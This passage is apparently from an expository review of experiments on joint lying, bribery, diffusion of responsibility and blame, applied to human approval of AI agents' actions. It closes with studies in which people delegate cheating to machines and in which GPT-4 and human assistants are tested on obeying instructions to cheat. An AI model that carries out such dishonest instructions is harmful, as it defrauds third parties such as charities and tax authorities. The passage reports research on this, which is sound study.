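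In the experiment, though, the free riders were the players who reported first. Honest B players, whose position is closer to an approver's, were about as likely to leave a lying partner as an honest one. They also had less to gain from a lying partner, who could raise the value of a match but not produce one. Only 4% of pairs combined a lying A with an honest B, so there is little evidence about such pairs.

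Gross and colleagues also ran versions in which participants could not choose whether to change partners. Some pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds, and other participants had to change partners every three rounds. This comparison tests rotation, which NIST recommends considering for dual authorization.

| | Same partner throughout | Free choice of partner | Forced change every three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
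| Pairs in which both were honest | 4.6% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| Lies that earned the maximum | 38% | 31% | 9% |
| Average gain from lying, per pair and three rounds | €12.08 | €10.79 | €10.23 |

Forced partner changes made it much harder to coordinate on a pair of 6s and stopped lying from spreading between partners. With a fixed partner, a player was 39% more likely to lie after the partner had lied than after the partner had been honest, while with forced changes the player was 8% less likely to. Yet the total gain from lying was only 15% lower than in fixed pairs, and that difference could easily be chance.

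The result also casts doubt on Weisel and Shalvi's idea that a decent base salary could limit joint lying. Every participant here received a guaranteed €3 a round, yet the overall amount of lying was similar to that in Weisel and Shalvi's study.

### When partners can also cheat each other

Partners who split their gains equally have no reason to mistrust each other, but real accomplices often do, because whoever acts last may be able to keep everything. *Trust and Trustworthiness in the Villain's Dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2024) added this possibility to the matching task. In the study, 378 students in Rome played 30 rounds in fixed groups of six.

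In each round, a player could stay out and earn 2 units, or enter and try to find a partner. The computer then made one partner A and the other B, and they rolled and reported as before. If their reports matched, each earned the reported number. But if B reported exactly one less than A, B earned the sum of the two numbers and A earned nothing. Otherwise, neither earned anything.

If A reports 6, B earns 6 units by matching it and 11 by reporting 5, so a selfish B will always undercut. An A who foresees this will report 1, the only number B cannot undercut, and each will earn 1 unit. Both would have earned more by staying out. So would two honest players, since honest reporting earns 1.07 units on average. Entering makes financial sense only for someone who hopes for a willing partner and plans to cheat either the experimenter or that partner.

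The researchers varied what players knew about each other's reports in the previous round:

| What players knew | Chose to enter | A reported 6 | Both reported 6 | B undercut A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their current partner's last report | 84% | 22% | 9% | 37% |
| The same, plus the partner's identity | 82% | 26% | 12% | 39% |
| The last reports and identities of everyone in the group who had played | 94% | 53% | 39% | 31% |

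Knowing a partner's identity made little difference by itself, but a public record made the most profitable form of joint cheating three to four times as common. With the record, players could see who had been reporting 6s and seek them out, and B had a reputation to protect. When A reported a 6, B matched it 74% of the time with a public record and less than 45% of the time without one.

By chance, the groups with a public record included more people who had taken part in many earlier experiments, and these groups had also lied more in a solo die-roll task at the start. This is unlikely to explain the result, because it held after the researchers removed the eight most dishonest of those groups.

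Information made a corrupt deal easier to arrange, as with the informed intermediary in Fan and colleagues' bribery game. A log that shows all colleagues who approves what could therefore help a dishonest proposer find the approver most likely to go along. But in the Rome experiment, only potential accomplices used the record. An auditor with the power to punish might use the same log to catch them.

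Whether pairs cheated more than individuals also depended on this information. With a public record, A players reported a 6 in 52% of rounds, compared with 34% when the same people had rolled alone. Without the record, A players reported 6s about as often as they had alone, and B players reported fewer. Andrighetto and colleagues interpret B's lower figure as less dishonesty, but the number of 6s is an imperfect measure because a B who answers a 6 with an invented 5 is also lying. Undercutting A in this way also saves the experimenter little money, since the total payout is 11 units instead of the 12 paid when both players report a 6.

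## Groups that talk, grow larger or see who is harmed

The paired officials in Schikora's bribery game could talk, had to agree and both profited, so the game cannot show which of these made them more corrupt than a lone official. In later die-roll experiments that varied such features one at a time, conversation spread lying more than shared profit did, at least when the lie had no obvious victim.

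### Talking before reporting

In *I Lie?* (Kocher, Schudy and Spantig, 2016), 273 participants in Munich watched a video of a die roll and typed in the number they saw. Reports of 1 to 5 earned €2 per point and a 6 earned nothing, so typing 5 always paid the most. The researchers could identify every lie because the computer chose the video.

Everyone first did the task alone. The second round had three versions:

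- 39 people did the task alone again.
- 39 groups of three saw the same roll, could chat anonymously for up to five minutes and then typed their numbers privately. If the three numbers differed, nobody earned anything.
- Another 39 groups did the same, except that each member earned money for their own number, whatever the others typed.

Of the people who stayed alone, 62% lied, compared with 90% of members in the groups that had to match and 86% in the groups with separate pay. The difference between the two kinds of group could easily be chance. Members with separate pay gained nothing from each other's lies and did not have to agree, so the chat alone raised lying by about 25 percentage points. They did profit from their own lies, however, so the result may not apply to an approver who has no stake.

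These figures also test the independence argument. If three people each lie with probability 0.615 and decide independently, all three will lie in 0.615³ = 23% of groups. Kocher and colleagues sorted the lone participants into imaginary groups of three and got the same 23%. All three members lied in 90% of the real groups that had to match and in 77% of those that did not. Correlated choices can't explain this, because correlation would leave each person's rate of lying at 62%. The chat must therefore have made more people willing to lie.

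Having time to think up an excuse does not explain the change. Another 39 people had five minutes to write down their thoughts before reporting, and 67% of them lied, not significantly more than without the writing. They came up with arguments for lying at least as often as the groups did. Excuses seem to lead to more lying when someone else offers or accepts them.

In 40 of the 78 groups, at least one member argued for lying, usually by pointing to the money, while members argued for honesty in only 19. In groups that exchanged arguments, an average of about three quarters of the arguments favoured lying. But 32 groups exchanged none, and at least 25 of those must have included a liar, since only seven of the 78 groups were entirely honest. Often someone apparently only had to suggest a number and the others went along.

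Groups lied less when someone in them argued for honesty. But people chose what to write, so these groups may have been more honest from the start.

The chats also seem to have changed what participants thought was normal. Participants guessed how people in an earlier experiment had reported, once before the second round and again at the end, and earned money for accurate guesses. Between the two guesses, the share of people they expected to claim the top payoff rose by 13 percentage points among participants who had stayed alone and by 31 to 36 points among those who had chatted. The second guess came after a third round, in which everyone reported alone again, so some participants may have raised their estimate to excuse lies they had already told.

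Choosing honest members offered little protection. In groups whose three members had all reported truthfully in the first round, 92% of members lied when they had to match and 79% when they did not. Excluding people who had rolled a 5 in the first round, and so had no reason to lie, the figures are 83% and 67%, based on only 13 groups.

Lying also rose with repetition. Among people who never joined a group, it went from 31% in the first round to 62% in the second and 72% in the third. By then, their rate no longer differed significantly from that of people who had been in a group.

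### Adding more people

Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty of Groups*, tested the effect of group size with 1,677 people in Britain and the United States, who met by video in groups of two to five. The study's table lists 447 groups, but its abstract gives 477.

All members of a group saw the same die roll and had ten minutes to agree on a number. Each then earned half that number in pounds, or nothing if they agreed on 6 or failed to agree. Among the 363 groups that could gain from lying and reached an agreement, 16% of pairs lied, compared with 27% of groups of three, 36% of groups of four and 38% of groups of five.

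If people had decided independently, larger groups would have lied less often. For 16% of pairs to lie, each person would have to consent 40% of the time, and five such people would all consent in only 1% of groups. The observed rise with group size is statistically strong (p = 0.002), but most of it comes from the difference between pairs and groups of four or five. The difference between groups of four and five could easily be chance.

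Muehlheusser and colleagues suggest that people feel less guilty when others could also have stopped the lie, but they did not measure guilt. There are at least two other possible explanations. A lie in a group of five benefits five people, so telling it may have felt more generous. A larger group is also more likely to include someone willing to suggest lying.

The researchers could partly check the last explanation. After the group task, participants took a music quiz alone, with a small bonus for six correct answers. Three questions were so hard that a perfect score almost certainly meant the person had broken the rules by looking up answers. By this measure, 31% of men and 25% of women cheated.

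Groups with no cheaters lied 23% of the time, compared with 30% for groups with one cheater, 38% with two and 52% with three. Members' honesty therefore matters, but it explains only a small part of the effect of group size. Each extra member raised the chance of a lie by 7.2 percentage points in a model that accounted for whether the group was all male, and by 5.9 points when the model also included the number of cheaters. The quiz came after the group task, so being in a group that lied may have made some people more willing to cheat on it.

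All-male groups lied far more often than others, in 50% of cases, compared with 19% for groups with exactly one woman and 27% for all-female groups. Adding more women after the first made no consistent difference. The earlier bribery experiment by Frank and colleagues also found that all-male groups were the most corrupt in Germany, but not in China.

Another 22 groups could have gained from lying but never reached an agreement, because at least one member did not enter a number. Muehlheusser and colleagues suspect that these members held back on purpose. They may have been vetoing a lie, but this happened in at most 6% of the 385 groups that could have gained from lying.

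The experiment had no participants who reported alone, so it cannot show whether pairs lie more than individuals. Three of the same researchers made that comparison in an earlier study and found no overall difference. Lying also varies greatly between settings. Groups of three lied 27% of the time here and about 90% in Munich. The online participants could see each other's faces, were 40 years old on average and could earn at most £2.50 each from the task, compared with €10 in Munich. Any of these differences might have made them more honest.

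### A charity that pays for the lie

In both of these experiments, the researchers provided the money, and participants may not have thought of them as victims. Castillo, Choo and Grimm (2022), in *Are groups always more dishonest than individuals?*, repeated the Munich experiment with a charity as the victim. Its members perform as clowns for sick children in hospitals near the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. For every extra euro a participant claimed, the charity received one euro less.

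The researchers compared 30 individuals with 30 groups of three in each version. Group members had to report the same number to earn anything, and individuals could write down their thoughts first. In the last version, the charity also received an anonymous copy of the die rolls, reports and messages.

| Who lost money | Individuals who claimed too much | Groups that claimed too much | Average excess per individual | Average excess per group member |
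|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 40% | 67% | €2.14 | €3.26 |
| The charity | 37% | 43% | €2.26 | €1.80 |
| The charity, which saw the decisions | 27% | 28% | €0.94 | €0.26 |

The averages in the last two columns also count people who claimed less than they were due so that the charity would get more.

When the researchers paid, groups lied more than individuals, as in Munich. When the charity paid, the difference was too small to detect, but this doesn't show that groups and individuals are equally honest. Across both charity versions, 35% of groups and 32% of individuals claimed too much. The samples were so small that the true rate for groups could plausibly be anywhere from 14 percentage points below the rate for individuals to 20 points above it.

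Castillo and colleagues think people did not want to be the one who suggested taking money from a charity. The chats fit this explanation, since groups wrote fewer messages in favour of over-claiming when the charity paid. Greater generosity in groups is a less likely explanation, because 41 individuals and 39 groups kept about the same amount when the researchers removed the die and asked them to divide money between themselves and the charity.

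A visible victim does not always have this effect. In Schikora's bribery game, pairs of officials were more corrupt than lone officials, although their deals cost other participants or a charity money. The pairs had a relationship with a briber to maintain over ten rounds, whereas the Erlangen-Nuremberg groups made a single decision together. The pairs in Bachler and colleagues' study also had no such relationship and, like the Erlangen-Nuremberg groups, took about as much as individuals.

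Castillo and colleagues recommend that organisations make clear who suffers when employees cheat. A permission prompt could do this by naming the people whose data a command would expose. However, the charity mainly changed what people proposed to each other. Among individuals, the share who lied fell from 40% to 37%, which could easily be chance. Naming a victim might have less effect on a user who answers a prompt in private than on a committee, because the user has no colleagues to feel embarrassed in front of.

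Participants whose group had over-claimed were also more likely to lie when they next reported alone, even after the researchers accounted for how they had behaved before joining the group. This happened whether the money came from the researchers or the charity.

### A wider set of group experiments

Leib and colleagues combined 34 studies of groups that could profit from lying, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. The studies used 21 different tasks, so the researchers converted the results to a common score:

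(group's report − honest report) ÷ (highest possible report − honest report)

Suppose three people in the Munich task see a 3 and all report a 4. The highest-paying report is 5, so their score is (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 50%. An honest report scores 0% and the most profitable lie scores 100%. When only the participants can see the die, the score uses the average result of honest play instead of the true number, so an average of 50% can mean that every group scored 50% or that half of the groups lied as much as possible and the rest were honest.

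| How the group decides | Average score | Versions of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Members make one report together | 45% | 29 |
| Members report separately, at the same time | 25% | 37 |
| Members report in turn, each seeing the previous report | 38% | 56 |

An approval step is most like reporting in turn, because the proposer goes first and the approver responds. But the averages are not good evidence that reporting in turn is safer than deciding together, because the experiments differed in many other ways. After adjusting for some of these differences, Leib and colleagues found only weak evidence that groups lied more when they decided together what to report than when they reported in turn (p = 0.058). Neither arrangement differed clearly from reporting at the same time.

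Another problem with the 25% average is that 19 of the 37 versions behind it come from two articles, published in 2013 and 2016, that Francesca Gino co-authored. The Data Colada blog post *Clusterfake* describes evidence of fraud in four of Gino's articles. The one it examines, from 2012, is not in the meta-analysis.

Many Co-Authors' *Paper #90*, a page where Gino's collaborators disclose where their data came from, does not list the 2013 article as retracted. Both of her co-authors on that article say there that they never had the raw data. The page does not cover the 2016 article or a third study Gino co-authored, from 2017, which is also in the meta-analysis.

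The 2016 article affects the average most because it supplied 17 versions of a puzzle task with an average score of 9%. Without those versions, the simple average for groups reporting at the same time would be about 40%, close to the averages for the other two arrangements. The researchers' more detailed analysis required data that identified each group, so the 2013 and 2016 articles did not affect it.

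That analysis covered 99 versions and related the scores to features of each experiment:

- **Harm to others.** Scores were 17.5 points lower when a lie cost another participant or a charity money. This came from experiments in which members reported at the same time, including an earlier version of Castillo and colleagues' study. When members reported in turn, scores were 17.6 points higher if the lie harmed others, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.073).
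- **Money.** When members reported in turn, each extra dollar the group could earn went with a score 1.3 points higher.
- **Unequal pay.** Scores did not clearly differ between groups whose members gained equally and groups whose members did not. This does not contradict Weisel and Shalvi, who halved cheating by giving one partner a fixed wage, because the unequal category also includes partners who still gained something from the lie.
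- **Group size.** Groups of two and three had similar scores. Hardly any experiments used larger groups, so this is compatible with the increase that Muehlheusser and colleagues found between pairs and groups of four or five.
- **Setting.** Scores were 27 points lower in field studies than in laboratories. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how often colleagues lie together at work.

In the matching die-roll task, Leib and colleagues also found that 68% of second players matched every report when the first player reported a 6 in every round, compared with 26% otherwise. The players probably influenced each other, since a first player whose partner always matched had good reason to keep reporting 6s.

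The meta-analysis doesn't show whether a second person increases lying, because it compares groups only with other groups. It also leaves out experiments in which liars risked a penalty. An approver who could be fired for a false signature has a reason to refuse that none of these participants had.

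## People who share responsibility for a harmful choice

The larger groups in Muehlheusser and colleagues' experiment may have lied more because each member felt less responsible, or because members persuaded each other to lie. To isolate the effect of sharing a decision, researchers need participants who cannot talk to each other.

One possible cause of diffused responsibility is that people in a group doubt that their own choice matters. A person is pivotal if their choice alone would change the outcome. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) tested whether people do more harm when they are less likely to be pivotal.

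### Money or the life of a mouse

In an experiment in Bonn, 124 people each chose between taking €10 and saving a healthy young mouse. If they took the money, the experimenters gassed the mouse; otherwise it lived for about two more years. Participants watched a video of a mouse being gassed before they chose. They learned only afterwards that these were surplus laboratory mice, which would all have been killed without the experiment.

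Another 128 people made the choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Members chose at the same time and could not communicate. Each member who took the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if at least one member took it, all eight mice died.

Of the people who decided alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups (p = 0.04), and every mouse in the group version died.

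The rule explains the deaths of all the mice better than diffusion does. If group members had taken the money only 46% of the time, all eight would have refused in 0.54⁸ = 0.7% of groups, so nearly every mouse would have died anyway. The evidence for diffusion is that group members took the money 12.6 percentage points more often. The effect may be larger than that, because a group member who took the money shared in killing eight mice rather than one.

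### What people believed about their influence

After choosing, group members estimated the probability that all seven others had refused the money, in which case their own choice would have decided the outcome. Those who gave higher estimates were less likely to have taken the money (rank correlation −0.54).

Falk and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the mice's deaths would bother someone as much as losing m euros, and this person believes they are pivotal with probability v. Taking the money is worth 10 − m. Refusing is worth −(1 − v) × m, because the mice may die anyway. Taking the money is therefore better when

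v × m < 10

Someone with an m of €40 would refuse the money when deciding alone, where v is 1, but would take it in a group if v were below 25%. Some people do not reason this way, since 17.9% of those who were certain that refusing would save no mice still refused.

The link between beliefs and choices is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups and individuals. People who had just taken the money had a motive to say their choice made no difference. As a check, the researchers asked 87 outsiders to predict behaviour in a similar experiment, and their average estimate was about the same as the participants'. That makes a large self-serving bias unlikely. But kind people may both refuse the money and expect others to refuse it.

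In that similar experiment, people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, one selfish choice was enough to cancel a joint donation of €120. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. Participants then unexpectedly had to choose again, after group members had learned that turning down the money probably wouldn't save the donation. The share taking the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points in groups and barely changed among individuals.

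### When people know the harm has not happened yet

In another version, 240 people in 30 groups decided one after another, and each saw how many earlier members had taken the money. The table gives the share who took it in each situation. Some of the counts are calculated from the percentages Falk and colleagues report.

| Situation | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 40% | about 40% |
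| Going first in a group | 13 of 30 (43%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Going later, donation still intact | 15 of 57 (26%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Going later, donation already destroyed | 145 of 153 (95%) | 179 of 185 (97%) |

People who could see that the donation was still intact were no more selfish than people who decided alone, so being in a group did not by itself make them careless about harm they could still prevent. However, they had just watched everyone before them hold back, which may have encouraged them to do the same. An approver is in the opposite position, because the proposer has already endorsed the action.

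### Why approval is a different rule

In the Bonn groups, one person could cause the harm and no single person could prevent it. Under approval, either party can stop the act. An approver who receives a harmful request is pivotal, because the proposer has already decided to act and a refusal would prevent the harm. In the formula, v is 1, so the approver should be as careful as someone who decides alone.

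The effect on the proposer depends on how the proposer gains. Someone who submits a false expense claim gains only if the approver approves it. A refusal prevents both the gain and the harm, so the chance of refusal doesn't change whether the claim seems worth making, unless a refusal also brings a penalty.

The case is different if the proposer gains whatever the approver does. For example, skipping an hour of testing before submitting work saves the proposer's time either way, but causes harm only if the approver misses the problem. If the proposer expects a catch rate of c, and m is the potential harm, skipping the tests looks worthwhile when the hour is worth more than (1 − c) × m. A proposer who expects a catch rate of 90% will accept ten times as much potential harm as one who expects no check.

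### What each party has to believe

Requiring approval can therefore diffuse responsibility, but only if the proposer believes the approver will catch any problems and the approver believes the proposer has already dealt with them.

An invented example shows how much damage these beliefs can do. Suppose one action in 100 would cause €500 of harm, and a careful check costs €1 of someone's time and finds 90% of the problems. For a person working alone, a check prevents an average of

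€500 × 0.01 × 0.9 = €4.50

of harm, so it is worth the €1. Now suppose there are two people, and each believes the other's check finds 90% of the problems. Each then thinks that only one action in 1,000 is still harmful, so a second check would prevent just €0.45 of harm and is not worth doing. If both reason this way, nobody checks, and one action in 100 causes harm. A single careful person would have let through one in 1,000.

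The approver in this example could stop the harm by refusing, but does not realize this and sees no reason to look for harm. To an observer, this is hard to tell apart from approval fatigue, although it can happen on the first request.

A proposer who knows that an action breaks a rule thinks, "They would say no if this were really wrong," and the approver thinks, "They wouldn't ask if this weren't allowed." The experiments in Bonn did not test such beliefs, because every participant knew exactly what each option would do.

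### When both people must choose the harm

Other experiments suggest that sharing a decision can make people more selfish, even when any one of them could prevent the selfish outcome. In the basic version of an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, by Kuang, Dana and Weber, one person could give up $1 so that someone else got $4 more. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a review of such experiments, 74% did so.

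In another version, two people decided, and the selfish outcome happened only if both chose it. Human approval follows the same rule, since an action happens only if the agent proposes it and a person approves it. Kuang and colleagues report significantly less generous behaviour when they blurred the link between choices and outcomes in ways like this.

Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a blog post about the experiment, offers one explanation for such a result. Some people are generous only to avoid condemnation, and when two people must agree on the selfish outcome, nobody can single out either of them. People's doubts about whether their own choice will decide the outcome cannot easily explain the result, because a selfish choice brings gain or does harm only if the other person consents, and in that case it is decisive.

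The comparison of bribery and embezzlement supports the same conclusion. In Verbel's experiment, 59% of the 174 students would accept a bribe and 50% would embezzle, although the official's choice decided the outcome in both cases. To test whether bribery seemed more acceptable, Verbel had 45 other students guess how their peers would judge each act. About 76% guessed "very socially inappropriate" for accepting the bribe and 80% for embezzling, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shared responsibility and the wish to return a favour both remain possible explanations for the higher rate of bribery.

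### Blame after delegating a decision

People who share a decision may also expect less punishment for it. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with groups of four students in Zurich. Player A could split 20 points equally, giving each player 5, or unfairly, giving A and B 9 each and the other two 1 each. A could also hand the decision to B, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one of the other two could spend a point to take up to 7 points away from the other players.

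| How the unfair split came about | Average loss for A | Average loss for B |
|---|---|---|
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A delegated to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A delegated to a die, which produced it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to B reduced A's punishment by more than two thirds, although A could have guaranteed a fair split. Delegating to a die reduced it less. The A players seem to have anticipated this, since 56% of them delegated to B when punishment was possible and only 17% when it was not.

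Delegation shifted the blame but did not make unfair splits more common. When the disadvantaged players could punish, the split was unfair in 39% of groups where A could delegate and 38% of groups where A could not.

The result doesn't carry over directly to an approver, because A left both options open for B, whereas a proposer asks for consent to one particular act. Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility that can apply to both situations. It divides responsibility according to how much each person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, and it predicted punishment in their experiments better than measures based on unequal payoffs or unkind intentions.

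Suppose an agent proposes something harmful in 10% of sessions and its user approves 90% of harmful proposals. The probability of harm starts at 9%, rises to 90% when the agent makes the proposal and reaches 100% when the user approves it. The agent accounts for 81 of the 91 percentage points of that increase, or 89% of the responsibility, and the user for 11%. If the user normally approved only 10% of harmful proposals, the user's share would be 91%.

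On this measure, a careful user who makes one mistake is more responsible than a user who approves nearly everything. The measure may describe how people punish, but it would be a bad rule for deciding whom to punish, because approvers could escape blame by being known for carelessness.

Observers may blame whoever seems to have made the decision. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill in which one company made the decisions about a faulty rig and another installed it. They held the company that made the decisions more responsible. Similarly, a person who approves an agent's command can seem to have made the decision, and the agent only to have carried it out, even if the agent came up with the command.

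### Blame when the partner is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake with loan applications. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale where 100 meant that it lay entirely with the human employee in question.

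| The employee and the mistake | Beside an AI | Beside a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, discrimination (first experiment) | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Someone else, falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| The participant, loans that clients could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Someone else, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| The participant, discrimination (fourth experiment) | 55.6 | 45.3 |

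People assigned the human 7 to 13 points more responsibility beside an AI, about 10 on average. They even assigned more responsibility to themselves. This may be partly because they saw the AI as less free to choose. In the second experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point gap, though this is a statistical association between two judgments by the same people.

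Another limitation is that the scale made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so whatever they withheld from the AI went to the human. The results show that participants assigned less blame to an AI than to a colleague, but not that they were angrier at the human. When participants imagined themselves in the team, they took less than half of the responsibility with a colleague and about half with an AI. Working with an AI may have made it harder for them to shift blame, rather than making them blame themselves too much.

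Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, and all the situations were imaginary. The human never had the job of approving what the AI proposed, a setup the researchers suggest testing next.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) also found that people blamed the human more than the AI, even when both made the same decision. Participants blamed the user less when they could also consider the developer's role. People may therefore blame an approver less if someone mentions the company that built the agent.

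People still assign some blame to AI systems. In research described in Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people held an AI driving assistant partly responsible for what happened, even though they called it a mere tool. They did not hold a navigation instrument without AI responsible in the same way. This is compatible with the bank experiments, and people seem to assign an AI more of the blame than an ordinary instrument but less than a human colleague.

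### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

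Approvers can easily come to share responsibility for a harmful choice. Suppose a hospital clerk approves an agent's database command that the clerk cannot read, and the command exposes patients' records. The log shows that the clerk approved the command, but not that the clerk had no way to judge it or that the hospital expected hundreds of approvals a day.

A person is a moral crumple zone only if they are blamed for something they had little control over. A manager who understood a fraudulent request and approved it for a bonus had control, and deserves the blame. The bank experiments support one part of Elish's idea, that blame tends to move towards the human, but it was unclear in their stories how much control the human had.

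### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

Felt responsibility is a person's sense of being answerable for an outcome, and it can affect what they do before any harm occurs. Assigned blame is decided afterwards, by other people or by the person looking back. An approval step can increase one without increasing the other.

Some evidence suggests that working with a machine makes people feel less responsible, much as working with a person does. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Human-Robot Teams* describes how the presence of others weakens the sense of agency, the feeling that one's own actions caused an event. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* covers an experiment in which people had to stop a growing shape to avoid losing points. Some had an artificial partner that would step in if the shape became dangerously large, as a proposer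 might expect an approver to do.

In *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people divide money alone, with another person or with a computer. People made more selfish choices with a computer than alone, and behaved much the same with a human partner as with a computer. The study also found that the type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt.

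This seems to conflict with the bank experiments, in which people assigned themselves more responsibility alongside an AI. But those participants judged an imaginary failure that an audit had already traced to their team, while Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants made a real choice. People may well accept more responsibility when looking back on a failure than they feel when they click "yes".

If so, blaming approvers will make them more careful only if they expect the blame and can do something to avoid it. The Zurich players met both conditions. Among A players who could not delegate, the threat of punishment raised the share who chose the fair split from 35% to 63%. A threat could similarly deter an approver from knowingly accepting a corrupt request. It could not deter an approver who cannot tell a harmful command from a harmless one, and blaming that person may even do damage, because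 a company that expects its approvers to take the blame has less reason to make its agent safer.

If an approver could check an action but assumes the proposer already has, correcting that assumption may work better than a penalty. In the example with the €1 check, the approver thinks only one action in 1,000 is harmful, so a check has a 0.09% chance of preventing harm. Checking would seem worthwhile only if the approver expected to personally lose more than €1,111 for each missed problem. But an approver who already cares about the €500 of harm would start checking without any penalty after learning that nobody had looked at the action yet.

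## People who hand a dishonest task to an AI

An approver who wants to prevent harm has a reason to check an AI agent's actions, but the agent's user may benefit from letting misconduct through. For example, if an agent inflates an expense claim, the user who receives the permission prompt also collects the money.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who could earn more if a machine cheated for them. Their 13 experiments also compared how often humans and AI models obeyed instructions to cheat. Participants cheated far more through a machine than when they did the reporting themselves, especially when they could get the machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

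### From explicit rules to a profit dial

In the first experiment, 597 Americans watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants typed in the reports themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

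| Who made the reports | What the participant did | Honest choice | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each number | Report every roll as it fell | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Set the number to report for each possible roll | Match all six | About 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports | Pick the set without false reports | About 50% |
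| A program with a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Choose "maximize accuracy" | 12–16% |

The range in the last row covers this experiment and a second one with 801 people, of whom 205 had to report for themselves and 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, whichever program they were offered, and those who did were about as honest as the people in the first experiment who had to delegate.

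If half of the participants delegated and about 85% of those asked for some cheating, roughly 42% of everyone offered the dial cheated through it, compared with only 5% of people who had to report for themselves. It is therefore unlikely that the dial merely attracted people who would have cheated anyway.

The percentages are not fully comparable, because only one of the dial's seven positions was honest. Someone who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time, which is close to the observed rate. But participants did not choose at random. According to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, between a third and a half of those who asked for cheating chose "maximize profit", compared with the sixth expected from random settings. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues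 compared the reported numbers instead of these categories.

### Why vagueness mattered

Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid profitable lies partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to enter something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". A participant who turns a dial towards profit leaves the program to work out the lie, and can say afterwards that they never asked for one. In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview with two of the researchers, Rahwan compares this to telling someone to minimise your tax burden and then looking the other way.

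Honesty also fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. Vagueness cannot explain that drop, because an explicit rule is no vaguer than a typed report. Participants may have found it easier to lie when the program made the false report, or when they could decide once instead of ten times.

The programs also differed in more than vagueness, so *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) used the dial for all 788 participants and varied only the information they had about it. Half could preview what the program would report for ten example rolls at each setting. Separately, half saw the usual labels at the ends of the dial, and half saw "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

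The preview did not reduce cheating. On a scale from 1 (honest) to 7 (all sixes), the average setting was 4.28 with the preview and 4.09 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants did use the preview. They looked at 7.5 settings on average before deciding, compared with 2.8 without it, and they predicted their earnings more accurately.

The labels made a large difference:

- With "accuracy" and "profit", 11% chose the honest setting and 31% chose the most dishonest one.
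- With "honesty" and "cheating", 30% chose the honest setting and 20% chose the most dishonest one.

The dial therefore seems to have helped people avoid thinking of their choice as cheating, and uncertainty about what the machine would do was not the main reason they cheated. People may also have taken the word "cheating" as a sign that the experimenters disapproved, whereas maximising profit sounds like a reasonable aim in a paid study.

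### Requests in plain language

People usually instruct AI models in writing, and can be explicit or vague. In another die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 390 people wrote one instruction for a chatbot and one for a human assistant. They then said what they had wanted each to report.

Participants said that about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating, the same share as with explicit rules. Outside readers put the share at 40%, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some participants may have understated what they wanted, or the readers may have seen hints where none were intended. Scientific American quotes one participant who told the AI to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

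Far fewer people cheated by writing a prompt than by setting a dial, even though a prompt can be just as vague. This may be because the dial already offered profit as an option, while people writing a prompt had to put that goal into words.

In this task, people did not clearly ask the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human to. In a similar experiment about taxes, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%. The difference is small, but it could cost a tax authority a lot if many people behaved this way.

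### Human assistants refused more often

Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The people could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the writer of the instructions wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

The tax experiment used the same design, with 869 human assistants. The people who wrote the instructions had earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so hiding income reduced the donation.

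The table shows how often each kind of assistant fully obeyed an instruction to cheat as much as possible.

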